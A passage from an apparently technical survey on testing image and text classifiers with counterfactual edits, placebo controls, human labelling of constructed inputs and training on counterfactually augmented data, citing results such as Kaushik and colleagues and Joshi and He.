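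A placebo edit can measure the effect of the blur. The experimenter has the same model repaint the same area with different grass, so the feature stays the same. The score falls from 0.90 to 0.75, and this drop of 0.15 must come from the repainting. Comparing the sand picture with the placebo instead of the original gives a difference of 0.75 − 0.40 = 0.35. That figure still includes the effect of the harsher light, which the model added only when it painted sand.

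The subtraction also assumes that the effects add up. This assumption would fail if, for example, the blur lowered the classifier's score by 0.15 on grass but by 0.30 on sand, because without grass the classifier depends more on fine details of the animal.

| | Blur costs the same on both | Blur costs more on sand |
|---|---|---|
| Original, cow on grass | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Placebo, repainted grass | 0.75 | 0.75 |
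| Edit, cow on sand | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Original minus edit | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Placebo minus edit | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| True effect of the grass | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In the second column, the comparison with the placebo gives twice the true effect. Repainting the sand a second time is a rough check for this problem. If the score falls much further than it did when the model repainted the grass, the blur probably matters more on sand, though a second layer of blur may not have the same effect as the first. Rewriting texts twice also assumes that the effects add up.

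### Choosing a placebo

A placebo has to go through the same process as the edit. *PRISM* (2025), a method for editing medical images, includes a weaker check. The experimenters inverted and regenerated images without editing them, and a classifier's outputs hardly changed. Like the control for LANCE, this shows that inversion does little harm, but it doesn't show the same for repainting.

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) compares each edit with a placebo that uses the same operation, such as swapping one background for another of the same type. Alavi's program starts from images that are very easy or very hard for the classifier, and any large edit tends to move their extreme scores. For example, almost any change to an image with a score of 0.99 will lower that score.

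*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) used Google's Gemini to make some of its test images by editing ordinary pictures of animals to have the wrong number of legs. Gemini also regenerated the ordinary pictures with the number of legs unchanged, so both groups came from the same generator. Traces that Gemini leaves in every picture therefore don't distinguish the groups, but traces it leaves only when it adds or removes a leg still could.

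### Three axioms for an editor

Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models*, derive three tests from Pearl's theory of counterfactuals. Let f be an editor that receives an image x, its current feature values a, and the requested values a\*. Let P be a function that reads the feature values from an image. A perfect editor satisfies

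composition: f(x, a, a) = x

reversibility: f(f(x, a, a\*), a\*, a) = x

effectiveness: P(f(x, a, a\*)) = a\*.

Composition means that requesting the values an image already has leaves it unchanged. Reversibility means that undoing an edit restores the original, which is possible only if the edit loses no information. Effectiveness means that the edited image has the requested features. For the first two, Monteiro and colleagues measure the distance between the original image and the result, sometimes after repeating the edit to make small errors visible. For effectiveness, they usually need a trained network in place of P.

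The composition test applies a placebo edit, one that should leave the image unchanged, and measures how much the pixels change. Tiny coordinated changes can still alter a classifier's score greatly, so the experimenter should also run the tested classifier on the edited image.

An editor can do well on some of the tests and still be useless. One that returned every handwritten digit unchanged had perfect composition and reversibility, but when asked for a different digit, it produced the right one only 10.5% of the time. Practical editors have to balance preserving the original against making the requested change. A face editor that kept all the information it had extracted from the original changed the image by 3.7 units when asked for no change. When it kept only part of that information, its effectiveness score for changing a smile rose from 0.85 to 0.93 out of 1, but the unwanted change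 grew to 20.9 units.

Monteiro and colleagues also measured how confounding affects an editor. They trained one editor on digits with random hues and another on digits whose hue depended on the digit, then used each to change the digit while keeping the hue. The average error in hue was 1.3% of the colour scale for the first and 10.7% for the second. When 1% of the confounded digits had random hues and the training procedure sampled these exceptions more often, the second editor's error fell to 2.3%.

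The network that stands in for P can learn the same shortcut and accept an edit that changed a digit's colour but not its shape. CONIC's checking networks could do the same. A digit reader trained on the confounded data with 1% exceptions was 90.7% accurate, while one trained on digits with random hues was 99.2% accurate. Switching readers hardly changed the ranking of the editors, but this is only mildly reassuring because both sets of training data contained some exceptions.

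### An editor that passes and is still wrong

An editor might brighten the picture by a fixed amount whenever it replaces grass with sand, and darken it by the same amount when it replaces sand with grass. This editor would pass all three tests. It returns the original when asked for no change, restores the original after going from grass to sand and back, and produces ground that anyone would see as sand. Yet with these edits, a classifier that responded only to brightness would appear to depend on the grass.

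The axioms hold in every causal model, including one in which the ground determines the brightness. Passing the tests therefore shows that an editor is consistent with some causal model, but not necessarily the right one. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) suggests a stricter composition test, which compares changing several features one by one with changing them all at once. The imagined editor would pass this too, because the brightness depends only on the final ground. Measuring effectiveness for brightness as well would expose the problem, but someone would first have to think of including brightness among the features.

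### Comparing editors

*Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* (Melistas, Spyrou and colleagues, 2024) tested three types of editor on digits, faces and brain scans. A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses an image into a short code and redraws the image from it. A hierarchical VAE uses codes at several levels of detail. A generative adversarial network (GAN) is trained to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones.

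They kept composition and effectiveness but dropped reversibility, because some edits can't be undone. Someone who removes a beard from a picture, for example, can't recover the beard's exact shape from the shaved face. They added realism and also minimality, which measures whether the edit changed more than necessary. The hierarchical VAE did best on most tests. On one brain scan, it correctly shrank the fluid-filled ventricles, while the ordinary VAE left them unchanged and the GAN enlarged them.

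The GAN had the best realism score for faces edited according to the more complex of two causal diagrams, although it didn't preserve the person's identity or the background. A realistic edit can therefore still change features that should have stayed fixed. The experiment also shows that effectiveness is hard to measure. After edits to age or beards, the network that checked for baldness scored below 0.06 out of 1 for every editor. Melistas and colleagues blame the small number of bald people in the training data, but this shortage could have weakened the editors, the checking networks or both.

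Later comparisons have not settled on one set of tests. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) argues that the three axioms can't identify the best editor unless one editor does better on all of them. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) applies all three to diffusion models, whereas *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) omits composition, which it considers ill-defined for editors that use guidance. Guidance probably exaggerates the requested features even when the image already has them, so a placebo made with the same guidance is especially important for these editors.

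### What automatic scores miss

The realism score in this benchmark, the Fréchet inception distance, compares a set of edited images with a set of real ones. A network converts each image into a list of numbers, and the score compares the averages and spread of these numbers in the two sets. It doesn't compare an edited image with its own original, so replacing one realistic face with another doesn't worsen the score. It can also miss a faint editing trace that affects the tested classifier but not the scoring network.

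Image-text scores can also mislead, because the model that computes them may share the editing model's biases. LANCE's editing model made a lifeguard muscular. If CLIP, which checks the edits, has also learned that lifeguards are muscular, it will score the picture higher because of the unwanted muscles. Keeping only the highest-scoring edits would then make the confounding worse.

*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* identifies a similar problem in its own evaluation. Its six automatic measures can't detect a meaningless pattern if it fools both the tested classifier and the scoring networks, as some adversarial patterns do. The paper therefore also measures whether training on the edited images makes the classifier more accurate, because training on meaningless patterns would not. This test is slower, and a classifier can also learn editing artifacts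 in training.

More direct checks compare the edited image with the original. *EDCT-Bench* (Ding, Vasa and colleagues, 2026) tests models that answer questions about pictures and explain their answers. If the explanation for identifying a racket is that it has strings, for example, an image editor replaces the strings with a solid surface and the experimenters ask again. To check the edit, a program outlines the target object, aligns the two pictures and counts the changed pixels. It accepts the edit if more than 10% of the pixels inside the outline and fewer than 30% of those outside have changed. It allows one retry, which fixes about a fifth of the failed edits, and excludes the rest.

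The 30% limit is loose, since an edit that altered a quarter of the background would pass. The program also can't detect whether the right thing changed inside the outline. However, Ding and colleagues repeated the test with a second editor. Their score is the share of edits after which the tested model's answer and explanation both fit the new picture. The table gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

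| Language model judging the answers | Edits by Gemini 3 Pro Image | Edits by FLUX.2 Max |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.53 | 0.54 |

Changing the editor moved the score by 0.01, while changing the judge moved it by 0.06 to 0.08. An artifact specific to one editor is therefore unlikely to explain the overall result. However, each score has a margin of error of about 0.06, and both editors may make the same unwanted changes because they were trained on similar images.

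### Asking people what changed

Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, expected their editor to make mistakes and paid people to record them. They used a GAN to generate 1,000 sets of eight faces. Each set was meant to cover every combination of light or dark skin, short or longer hair, and male or female appearance, with nothing else changed. Five people rated each face on each of seven features, and on how fake it looked. The researchers discarded faces that looked fake or ambiguous. They labelled the rest with the features the raters saw rather than the ones the GAN was meant to produce, because the two could differ. For example, raters saw a man in one image that was meant to show a woman.

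Balakrishnan and colleagues wanted to find out why gender classifiers make mistakes. An earlier study had tested commercial systems on portraits of politicians from African and Scandinavian countries and found that they made by far the most errors on dark-skinned women. Balakrishnan and colleagues trained two classifiers, which had the same weakness on a similar set of portraits. They fitted a statistical model to predict each classifier's errors on the synthetic faces from all the recorded features together. Gender, hair length, age, makeup and facial hair had clear effects, but the effect of skin colour was negligible.

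They attribute the difference to hair. Few light-skinned women in the portraits had short hair, so skin colour and hair length were confounded. If the classifiers tended to mistake short-haired women for men, they would make more errors on dark-skinned women even if they did not respond to skin colour. The portraits suggest adding more dark-skinned women to the training data, while the synthetic faces suggest adding short-haired women and long-haired men of every skin colour.

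The synthetic result isn't conclusive. The generator often added beards when it lengthened men's hair, but the raters recorded beards, so the statistical model could adjust for them. It also tended to add earrings when it turned a dark-skinned man into a woman, which the experimenters noticed only after the ratings were complete. If the classifiers treated earrings as a sign of a woman, they would have made unusually few errors on dark-skinned women, which could have hidden an effect of skin colour. The experiment also tested two research classifiers, not the commercial systems. The higher error rate on dark-skinned women in the portraits still matters to the people affected, whatever caused it.

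The 520,000 ratings cost about $6,000, at 1.2 cents each. A later project, *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023), used 555,000 human judgments to extend the approach to systems that check whether two pictures show the same person.

Checking a random sample takes less work. Alavi has a person check some of the edits that an automatic filter accepted, then calculates an upper bound δ on the share that changed the content the label depends on. If the person checks 100 edits and finds no mistakes, the 95% bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or about 3%. Suppose that 20% of the accepted edits change the classifier's answer. If none of these changes came from bad edits, the rate among the valid edits would be at most 0.20 ÷ (1 − 0.03), or 20.6%. If every bad edit changed the answer, the rate could be as low as (0.20 − 0.03) ÷ (1 − 0.03), or 17.5%. Mistakes that the checker can recognise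 would therefore make little difference to the estimated rate in this example.

People may miss editing traces that affect a classifier and notice others that don't. In *Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification* (2026), a radiologist with over 35 years' experience rated 70 edited and 30 real mammograms without knowing which were which. The edits had left some perceptible differences, but the real images also often received only middling ratings for realism. Such ratings can't show whether the differences affect a classifier, but a control classifier, as in the RadEdit experiments, provides some evidence.

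### Rebuilding the scene

The most direct check is to create the same situation in the real world. *3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021) instead tests classifiers on scenes drawn by a 3D graphics program. The program has a full description of the scene, so an experimenter can change one property exactly. In one test, they filled a mug with different mixtures of water, milk and coffee. The classifier's label stayed the same for every mixture in only 20.7% of the camera positions. The images being compared are all renderings, so each serves as a control for the others. But a classifier might still treat all renderings differently from photographs.

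Leclerc and colleagues tested whether a classifier's results on simulated scenes carried over to photographs by furnishing a real room to match a simulated one. For each object, they chose five simulated scenes that the classifier had labelled correctly and five that it had labelled wrongly. They then photographed the real object in the same position, using a phone app to match the view. The classifier was right on both the rendering and the photograph, or wrong on both, in 85% of cases. Since half the chosen scenes were failures, unrelated results would have agreed about 50% of the time. Agreement was lower for metal objects such as a hammer, perhaps because reflections are hard to simulate.

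These scenes varied the object's position and angle in a single room, so the 85% doesn't validate the experiment with the mug. The 85% is also for single images, and if disagreements occurred independently, both images in a counterfactual pair would agree with their photographs only 0.85 × 0.85, or about 72%, of the time. To confirm the effect of a feature, an experimenter should rebuild both scenes and check whether the difference between them persists.

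A few photographs can be enough to identify the cause of a large error. In *Dataset Interfaces*, Vendrow, Jain and colleagues (2023) prompted Stable Diffusion with "a photo of a plate in the grass", and an ImageNet classifier recognised only 2% of the resulting plates. Most plates in ImageNet have food on them, but almost all the generated plates were empty, so the missing food, rather than the grass, may explain the errors. Stable Diffusion also drew empty plates when the prompt didn't mention grass, so images made with the plain prompt would have been a useful placebo.

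Vendrow and colleagues then used ImageNet's own photographs of plates to teach the generator a new "word" for that kind of plate. With this word in the prompt, the classifier recognised 90% of the plates without grass and 75% of those in grass. When they asked the generator for empty plates, accuracy fell to 6%. To confirm that the missing food caused the drop, they photographed a real plate with and without food, on a table and in grass. This test supports their explanation of one failure, but it doesn't give a general agreement rate like the 85% for simulated scenes.

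### A procedure

For a classifier that may depend on grass, a researcher could proceed as follows.

1. List the features that must stay fixed, including light, shadows and the animal's pose. Decide which features, if any, may change along with the ground.
2. Make a sand version and a placebo with new grass from each photograph, using the same editor, settings and mask. Do the same for camels, with new sand as the placebo.
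3. Filter the sand versions and the placebos by the same rules, without looking at the tested classifier's answers. Record how many images fail, because the photographs that are easy to edit may not be typical.
4. Show a random sample to people who don't know the purpose of the experiment. Ask them to rate every listed feature and to describe any other difference they notice. If the edits often change something else, correct the editor and return to the second step.
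5. Run the classifier on the originals, placebos and edits. The difference between original and placebo estimates the effect of the traces, and the difference between placebo and edit estimates the effect of the ground plus any remaining off-target changes. If the first difference is nearly as large as the second, find a better editor, because the effects may not add up.
6. Repeat the test with an editor that works differently, such as cutting and pasting in place of a diffusion model. Run a control classifier on the same images.
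7. Photograph or find some real examples of both members of a pair, choosing cases in which the edit changed the classifier's answer and cases in which it did not. If the real pairs don't show the same pattern, trust the photographs and look for the feature that the edits changed by mistake.

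## Who can label an input that never occurs?

Probing a classifier with a constructed input doesn't require a correct label, but training on the input does, as does asking which rule the designers intended. A person usually has to supply that label. People can easily label an image of a cow on sand, but some constructed inputs are so unlike anything real that people don't know how to label them.

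### Questions about blurred digits

In learning theory, a membership query is a request for the label of an input that a learning program has chosen or constructed. In *Constructing Hidden Units using Examples and Queries*, Baum and Lang use such queries to copy an unknown network of simple units, each of which divides the space of inputs with a flat boundary. Their program starts with two inputs that have different labels, so at least one boundary must cross the straight line between them. It then queries the midpoint, whose label shows which half of the line to search next. Ten such queries locate a boundary to about a thousandth of the line's length. From enough points on the same boundary, the program can calculate the boundary's position.

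In a test with 200 input numbers and 30 units, the program reached 99% accuracy after 1.5 hours, while standard training was stuck at 90% after 150 hours. However, the labels came from the network being copied, which could label any input exactly.

Lang and Baum reported in 1992 that the method failed when people had to answer questions about handwritten digits. Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues (1997) write in *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* that the program typically asked about images like a blur halfway between a 5 and a 7, and that the answers were very inconsistent. Freund, Seung and colleagues (1997) add in *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm* that many of the images contained no recognisable character.

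The search itself causes this problem. The midpoint of two images is the average of their pixels, so it shows both digits at half strength. Each answer moves the search closer to the boundary between the digits, where people are least consistent. One wrong answer can also make the final result wrong. Suppose the true boundary is 60% of the way from the 5 to the 7, but someone labels the midpoint a 7. The program will then search only the first half of the line. Even if all later answers are correct, it will place the boundary at 50%.

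Angluin and colleagues therefore study queries to which a person may answer "I don't know". In one version of their theory, the finished classifier may give any label to an input that received this answer. They reason that if a person can't tell whether a blur is a 5 or a 7, it doesn't matter which label the classifier gives it.

Freund and colleagues use only natural inputs. They pick two classifiers at random from those that fit the labels so far, and request a label for an input only if the two disagree on it. The labeller should be able to recognise these inputs, but if two features always occur together, this method would never find an input that separates them.

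### Clear inputs without an agreed label

People can also disagree about the label of an input they fully understand. In the trolley problem, everyone can see what diverting the train would do, but people with different moral views judge it differently. Each person may be accurately reporting their own values, so more careful labelling wouldn't remove the disagreement.

In other cases, the concept is not defined for the input. Baum and Lang had this problem with parity, which is 1 if a list of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. Their program needed labels for lists containing values between 0 and 1, which parity doesn't cover, so they had to extend the definition first. Their version amounts to adding up the list, rounding the total to the nearest whole number and checking whether it is odd.

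They could also have rounded each number before counting the 1s, instead of rounding the total. The two definitions agree on every list of 0s and 1s, but not on the list 0.4, 0.4, 0.4. The total is 1.2, which rounds to 1 and gives a parity of 1, while rounding each number first gives three 0s and a parity of 0. Neither definition fits the ordinary meaning of parity better than the other. The choice did no harm in this experiment because the finished network only had to classify lists of 0s and 1s.

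An experimenter can try to find out why an input is hard to label by asking people to describe it first. If they can't say what it shows, the input is unrecognisable. If their descriptions match but their labels differ, the experimenter can ask for their reasons. Someone who follows a moral principle can often state it, while someone facing a case that the label's definition doesn't cover is more likely to say that the answer depends on what the label is for.

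### Images on which two classifiers disagree

People's reactions to an unrecognisable image can be evidence about a classifier, even though the image is useless as a training example. In *Controversial Stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020) compared neural networks as models of human vision. Accurate networks mostly agree with people on ordinary images, even if they use different features from one another. For example, one network might recognise pets by their appearance and another by traces of the phone cameras that owners use. The researchers therefore constructed images on which two networks disagreed and asked people what they saw.

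To make an image that network A labels 7 and network B labels 3, a program starts with random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels. Its aim is to raise the smallest of four probabilities:

- A's probability that the image contains a 7
- A's probability that it does not contain a 3
- B's probability that it contains a 3
- B's probability that it does not contain a 7.

If these are 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8, the score is 0.6, and the program has to make B more confident that there is a 3. Images had to score at least 0.75 to count as controversial.

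The program needs no correct label, and whatever a person sees in the finished image counts against at least one network. Seeing only a 7 counts against B, and seeing only a 3 counts against A. Seeing neither digit, or both, counts against both networks.

Golan and colleagues tested nine classifiers, including networks, on handwritten digits and seven on small photographs from ten categories, such as cats and horses. Thirty people rated the probability that each digit was present in 720 constructed images and 100 ordinary ones. They could rate every digit at zero, whereas Baum and Lang's search needs a definite label at each step. For the photographs, two groups of 30 people each rated 420 constructed images and 60 ordinary ones.

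Most of the classifiers had learned only to tell the classes apart. When the program paired two of these, people usually couldn't recognise anything in the images, which counted against both classifiers. One network still labelled such images as digits, even though its training had included pictures without digits. Classifiers that also modelled what the images in each class look like did better. On the digits, when one of these was paired with a classifier that had learned only to tell the classes apart, the image was almost always a recognisable digit that matched the label from the classifier that modelled the images.

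The best classifier in each experiment was of this kind, but neither predicted a person's ratings as well as the average of the other people's ratings did. That average is a fair standard because it allows for disagreement among people. The ranking of classifiers also depends on the choice of images, nearly nine in ten of which were constructed. On the ordinary images alone, some classifiers that had learned only to separate the classes matched people's ratings better than the best overall classifiers did.

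### Judging hypothetical behaviour

People may also have to judge constructed inputs so that a program can learn what they want. ReQueST, the method that Reddy and colleagues illustrated with the trolley problem, generates short sequences of hypothetical behaviour and asks a user to label each step good, unsafe or neutral. Several networks learn to predict these labels. The program then looks for four kinds of behaviour to ask about:

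- behaviour on which the networks disagree, because the answer is likely to change their predictions
- behaviour that they rate highly, because they may be approving of something the user would reject
- behaviour that they rate poorly, because ordinary experience may contain few unsafe examples
- behaviour unlike anything the user has already labelled.

The best balance between informative and realistic questions varied from task to task. The researchers designed a navigation task to favour unrealistic questions. Its training runs started far from a trap, while the test started near it. Questions about realistic routes would rarely involve the trap, so the method needed a realism weight of zero. With that setting, it learned to avoid the trap every time, while methods that asked only about behaviour from the training runs failed 75% of the time. In a car-racing game, the strictest realism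 setting worked best, which required each frame to follow from the previous one according to a learned simulator. An intermediate weight was best for handwritten digits.

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, used real people instead of simulated users. In one test, a program had to collect apples in a simulated arena without falling off the edge. Twenty people spent 160 hours in total exploring the arena, and a network learned from their recordings to predict what the program would see after each action. A contractor then watched 500 clips generated by this network and drew a curve for each, showing how good or bad every moment was. In a second round, a contractor judged 200 clips chosen for their very high or very low predicted ratings. The two rounds took about ten hours.

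The finished program ate two of the three apples on average. Its training involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than standard trial-and-error learning, and most of the falls happened when people made mistakes while exploring. Rahtz and colleagues say the generated clips must be high quality for people to give meaningful feedback.

The contractors also received instructions for rating the clips, with higher scores for approaching an apple and negative scores near the edge. The experiment therefore shows that people can apply a given rule to realistic generated clips, but not whether they can decide on a rule themselves. Because each round had only one contractor, it also couldn't reveal disagreement.

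### Has the class really changed?

Comparing two images may be easier than labeling one strange image. In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, a program edits an image until the classifier's prediction flips, and a teacher, comparing the edit with the original, only has to decide whether the class has really changed.

If only a watermark has changed, as in the earlier smiling-face example, the edited image is added to the training data with its original label. The teacher doesn't have to know that the watermark is a shortcut. After retraining the classifier, the program can repeat the process.

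The teacher's answers also help choose the best version of the classifier. Held-out images may contain the same confounding, so the researchers measure the share of edits that the teacher accepts as real changes of class. A higher share suggests that the classifier now responds to the intended feature.

With 1,000 images and a strong correlation between the features, average accuracy over the four combinations of class and shortcut rose from 51.3% to 79.6% on the smiling faces and from 51.1% to 94.5% on simple drawings of a square against a background. The method also improved a classifier of follicles, the structures in the ovary that contain egg cells, from 65.9% to 83.9%. "Growing" follicles are usually larger than "primordial" ones, but the definition depends on the layers of cells around the egg, so an expert can label an unusually small growing follicle.

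In most of these experiments, however, the teacher was another neural network, trained on data without the artificial correlation. Such data isn't available to someone whose features always occur together. A human teacher took part only in a test with the drawings, and only had to judge whether the square's brightness had changed. The human's answers improved the classifier, though less than the network's did. A teacher that answered at random reduced the classifier to guessing, so unreliable labels can be worse than no new labels. The human teacher could also only use an edit or discard it, so someone judging a half-smile couldn't answer "I don't know".

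### A smiling face stamped "SAD"

Comparing two images doesn't help if nobody has decided what the label means. The researcher Stuart Armstrong has written about concept extrapolation, which means safely extending a concept from the situations where it was defined to new ones. *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* describes HappyFaces, a set of images from the company Aligned AI for testing image classifiers on this task.

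In the labelled training images, every smiling face has the word "HAPPY" written across it and every unsmiling face has the word "SAD". A classifier could learn to use either the expression or the text. Another set of images contains all four combinations but no labels. From these two sets, a program has to learn one classifier for the expression and another for the text. A person then labels a mismatched image to show which classifier to use. If the image is a smiling face stamped "SAD", the label "happy" selects the expression classifier and "sad" selects the text classifier.

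When 10% of the unlabelled images were mismatched, the best method reported with the benchmark scored 92.5%, a substantial improvement on the 75% that mostly random behaviour can score. But even a perfect score would show only that the program had separated the two features, not which one the label referred to.

According to the benchmark's description, the person's answer is worth more than an ordinary label because it gives information about the program's true goal as well as the image. But one answer, like a single cow on sand, still leaves a mixed rule possible. For example, someone who answers "sad" may require both a smile and the word "HAPPY".

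### Finding an intention or making one

The argument also holds only if there was already a true goal to learn about. Suppose a developer is building a program to monitor patients' moods. She has reason to go by the expression before she sees any mismatched face, so her answer of "happy" reveals an intention she already had. Another developer has collected the same images without thinking about what "happy" should mean. When he answers "happy", he is deciding what the program will do from now on. Since both give the same answer, it can't show whether the intention existed beforehand. A hired labeller can report that the face is smiling, but can't choose the label for either developer without knowing what the program is for.

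People who label real documents sometimes settle on a rule as they work. *Active Learning with Oracle Epiphany*, by Huang, Li and colleagues, gives the example of someone sorting web pages by whether they are about basketball. She doesn't know how to label a page that sells basketball jerseys, so she leaves it and several similar pages unlabelled. Then she suddenly decides how to label all pages about basketball clothing. Earlier researchers had observed this behaviour in people sorting pages about cooking, gardening and travel. In the travel task, people decided separately about photography, rental cars and medical tourism.

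Huang and colleagues call this moment an epiphany. In their mathematical model, each new question about an undecided group of pages has a fixed probability β of producing a rule, so a rule takes 1/β questions on average, or ten if β is 10%. They treat the epiphany as the moment the person understands how to label the group, but her visible behaviour would be the same if she had tossed a coin and kept to the result.

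Varying the earlier questions is a partial test of whether people already had an intention about how to label the input. Huang and colleagues cite research showing that earlier questions can influence people's answers. An experimenter could ask some people about a series of portraits and others about a series of printed signs, then ask everyone about the smiling face stamped "SAD". If the groups answered differently, the earlier questions would have helped to create the answers. Matching answers would be weaker evidence of an existing intention, because people may pay more attention to faces than to text. Asking the same person again a week later would prove little, since she might remember her decision.

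If no earlier intention settles the question, someone has to choose a rule, as Baum and Lang did for parity, or leave the case undefined. Letting a classifier label a blurred digit arbitrarily may be harmless if nobody will ever write one. Arbitrary answers would be dangerous from a system trained only on adults that has to prescribe medicine for a baby. Before anyone uses such a system, the people responsible for it should decide what it must do with babies, or have it refer them to a doctor.

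## Does training on constructed inputs remove a shortcut?

If half of the cows and half of the camels in the training images stand on sand, a network can't tell them apart by looking for grass. Developers can create this mix by adding edited images to a confounded dataset. But removing one correlation doesn't guarantee that the network learns the intended feature, because the edits may leave other shortcuts in place or add new ones. The usual test is to train one classifier with edited inputs and another with the same number of ordinary inputs, then compare them on data in which the shortcut fails.

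### Film reviews with a revised partner

When the workers whom Kaushik and colleagues hired revised a negative review of a horror film, it gained a positive partner that still contained the word "horror". When a classifier trains on both versions, "horror" appears equally often with praise and criticism and no longer helps to predict the label. Training on the revised reviews alone only reverses the correlation, because in those reviews "horror" goes with praise. These are the percentages of correct answers on new original and revised reviews:

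| Training reviews | Linear classifier, original | Linear classifier, revised | BERT, original | BERT, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,700 revised | 58.3 | 91.2 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| 1,700 of each | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| 3,400 original | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |

The last two rows compare training sets with equal amounts of text. Replacing half of the original training reviews with revised ones lowered both classifiers' scores on original reviews by less than 2 points. On revised reviews, it raised the linear classifier's score by 33 points and BERT's by 9. But the same workers wrote the revised training and test reviews under the same instructions, so the classifiers may have learned some of the workers' habits.

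Tests on unedited texts are more convincing. Kaushik and colleagues tested five types of classifier on Amazon product reviews, tweets and Yelp reviews, and the mixed training data gave the better result in 14 of the 15 comparisons. With that data, BERT's accuracy rose from 80.0% to 85.1% on the Amazon reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% on the tweets and from 85.3% to 89.4% on the Yelp reviews.

The correlation cancels only if most original reviews have a revised version. The linear classifier scored 76.2% on revised reviews after training on the 1,700 revised reviews and 19,000 original ones, compared with 87.3% after training on equal numbers of each. BERT scored 93.9% with the larger mixture, so it needed fewer revised reviews than the linear classifier did.

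### A negative result with sentence pairs

Kaushik and colleagues also trained BERT on pairs of premises and hypotheses from SNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs. After training on 8,300 pairs, four-fifths of them edited, BERT correctly labelled 64.6% of the pairs with a rewritten premise, compared with 44.6% after training on 8,300 original pairs. Its accuracy on original pairs was 73.5% when the training data included edited pairs and 77.8% when it did not.

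Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, found that this advantage did not carry over to other data. Classifiers trained on the edited pairs generalised no better than those trained on a similar number of ordinary pairs, and some were less robust on difficult test examples. Huang and colleagues concluded that asking crowdworkers for edits in the standard way is not an effective method of collecting training data.

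Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, made a similar comparison by testing models on MNLI, which contains sentence pairs from many kinds of writing. BERT scored 60.2% after training on edited SNLI data and 59.7% after training on ordinary SNLI pairs, a difference within the variation between runs. RoBERTa, which was pretrained on more text than BERT, scored 70.0% with the edits and 73.8% without them. A network pretrained on more text may benefit less from the edits, but that alone wouldn't explain why RoBERTa scored lower with them.

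### Features that nobody edited

Joshi and He explain the loss with an example. The premise describes a lady standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. The hypothesis says that the two children near the lady are eating something. An editor changes "eating" to "drinking" and the label from "entailment" to "contradiction". The word "two" now appears with both labels, just as "horror" did in the film reviews, so the classifier learns to ignore it. The classifier will then fail on a hypothesis that mentions three children, because there the number matters.

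They formalise this with a simple model. The label y is 1 or −1. Robust features, x_r, have the same relation to the label in new data as in the training data. Spurious features, x_s, may not, so they correspond to shortcuts. Each group of features equals the label times a fixed list of numbers, plus random noise:

x_r = y · μ_r + noise

x_s = y · μ_s + noise.

The classifier is a weighted sum of the features, fitted by minimising the average squared error. If the noise has variance 1 and both μ_r and μ_s have length 1, the best weights are μ_r/3 for the robust features and μ_s/3 for the spurious ones. The weights are equally large because both sets of features predict the label equally well in the training data. If the classifier used only the robust features, the best weights would be μ_r/2 for the robust features and 0 for the spurious ones.

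Now suppose an editor reverses the label of every example and shifts the robust features by −2yμ_r, which moves them to where the opposite class usually lies. The spurious features stay where they were. Across the original and edited examples, the average product of the label and x_s is

½ · μ_s + ½ · (−μ_s) = 0.

The spurious features therefore get a weight of zero, and the robust features get the ideal weight, μ_r/2. The editor doesn't need to know what the spurious features are.

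This works only if the editor changes all the robust features. Suppose there are two groups, r₁ and r₂ (in the example, the verb and the number of children), and the editor changes only r₁. Then the average product of the label and r₂ is also zero, for the same reason, and the classifier ignores r₂.

Incomplete edits can be worse than none. Let a be the squared length of the part of μ_r that belongs to r₁. This is the share of the robust signal that the edits cover, from 0 to 1. Joshi and He measure a classifier's error as the average squared difference between its output and that of the ideal classifier, on new data where the spurious features are unrelated to the label. Working this out gives

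error without edits = 1/6

error with incomplete edits = (1 − a) / (2(1 + a)).

If the edits cover a fifth of the signal, the error is 1/3, twice the error without edits. The two errors are equal when the edits cover half of the signal. Joshi and He put this threshold at about 77%, but their proof leaves out the correlation between the edited and unedited robust features.

The threshold also depends on how much the shortcut changes. If the spurious features point to the wrong label in the new data, rather than being unrelated to it, the error of the classifier trained without edits rises to 7/18. The classifier trained on edits ignores those features, so its error stays the same, and it does better whenever a is above 1/8. In this case, edits can help even if they miss most of the robust features.

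This might also explain why the edits helped more with reviews than with sentence pairs. A worker who reverses a film review usually has to change several expressions of opinion, while changing a single word is often enough to change the relation between two short sentences.

### One kind of edit at a time

To test this explanation, Joshi and He sorted the edited sentence pairs by the kind of change. They trained RoBERTa on either 700 original examples plus 700 edits of one kind, or 1,400 ordinary examples, and tested it on several kinds of edit. The table gives the percentages of correct answers.

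| Training data | Word replaced | Words inserted | Phrase replaced | Number changed | Negation changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 |
| Word replaced | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 |
| Words inserted | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 |
| Phrase replaced | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 |

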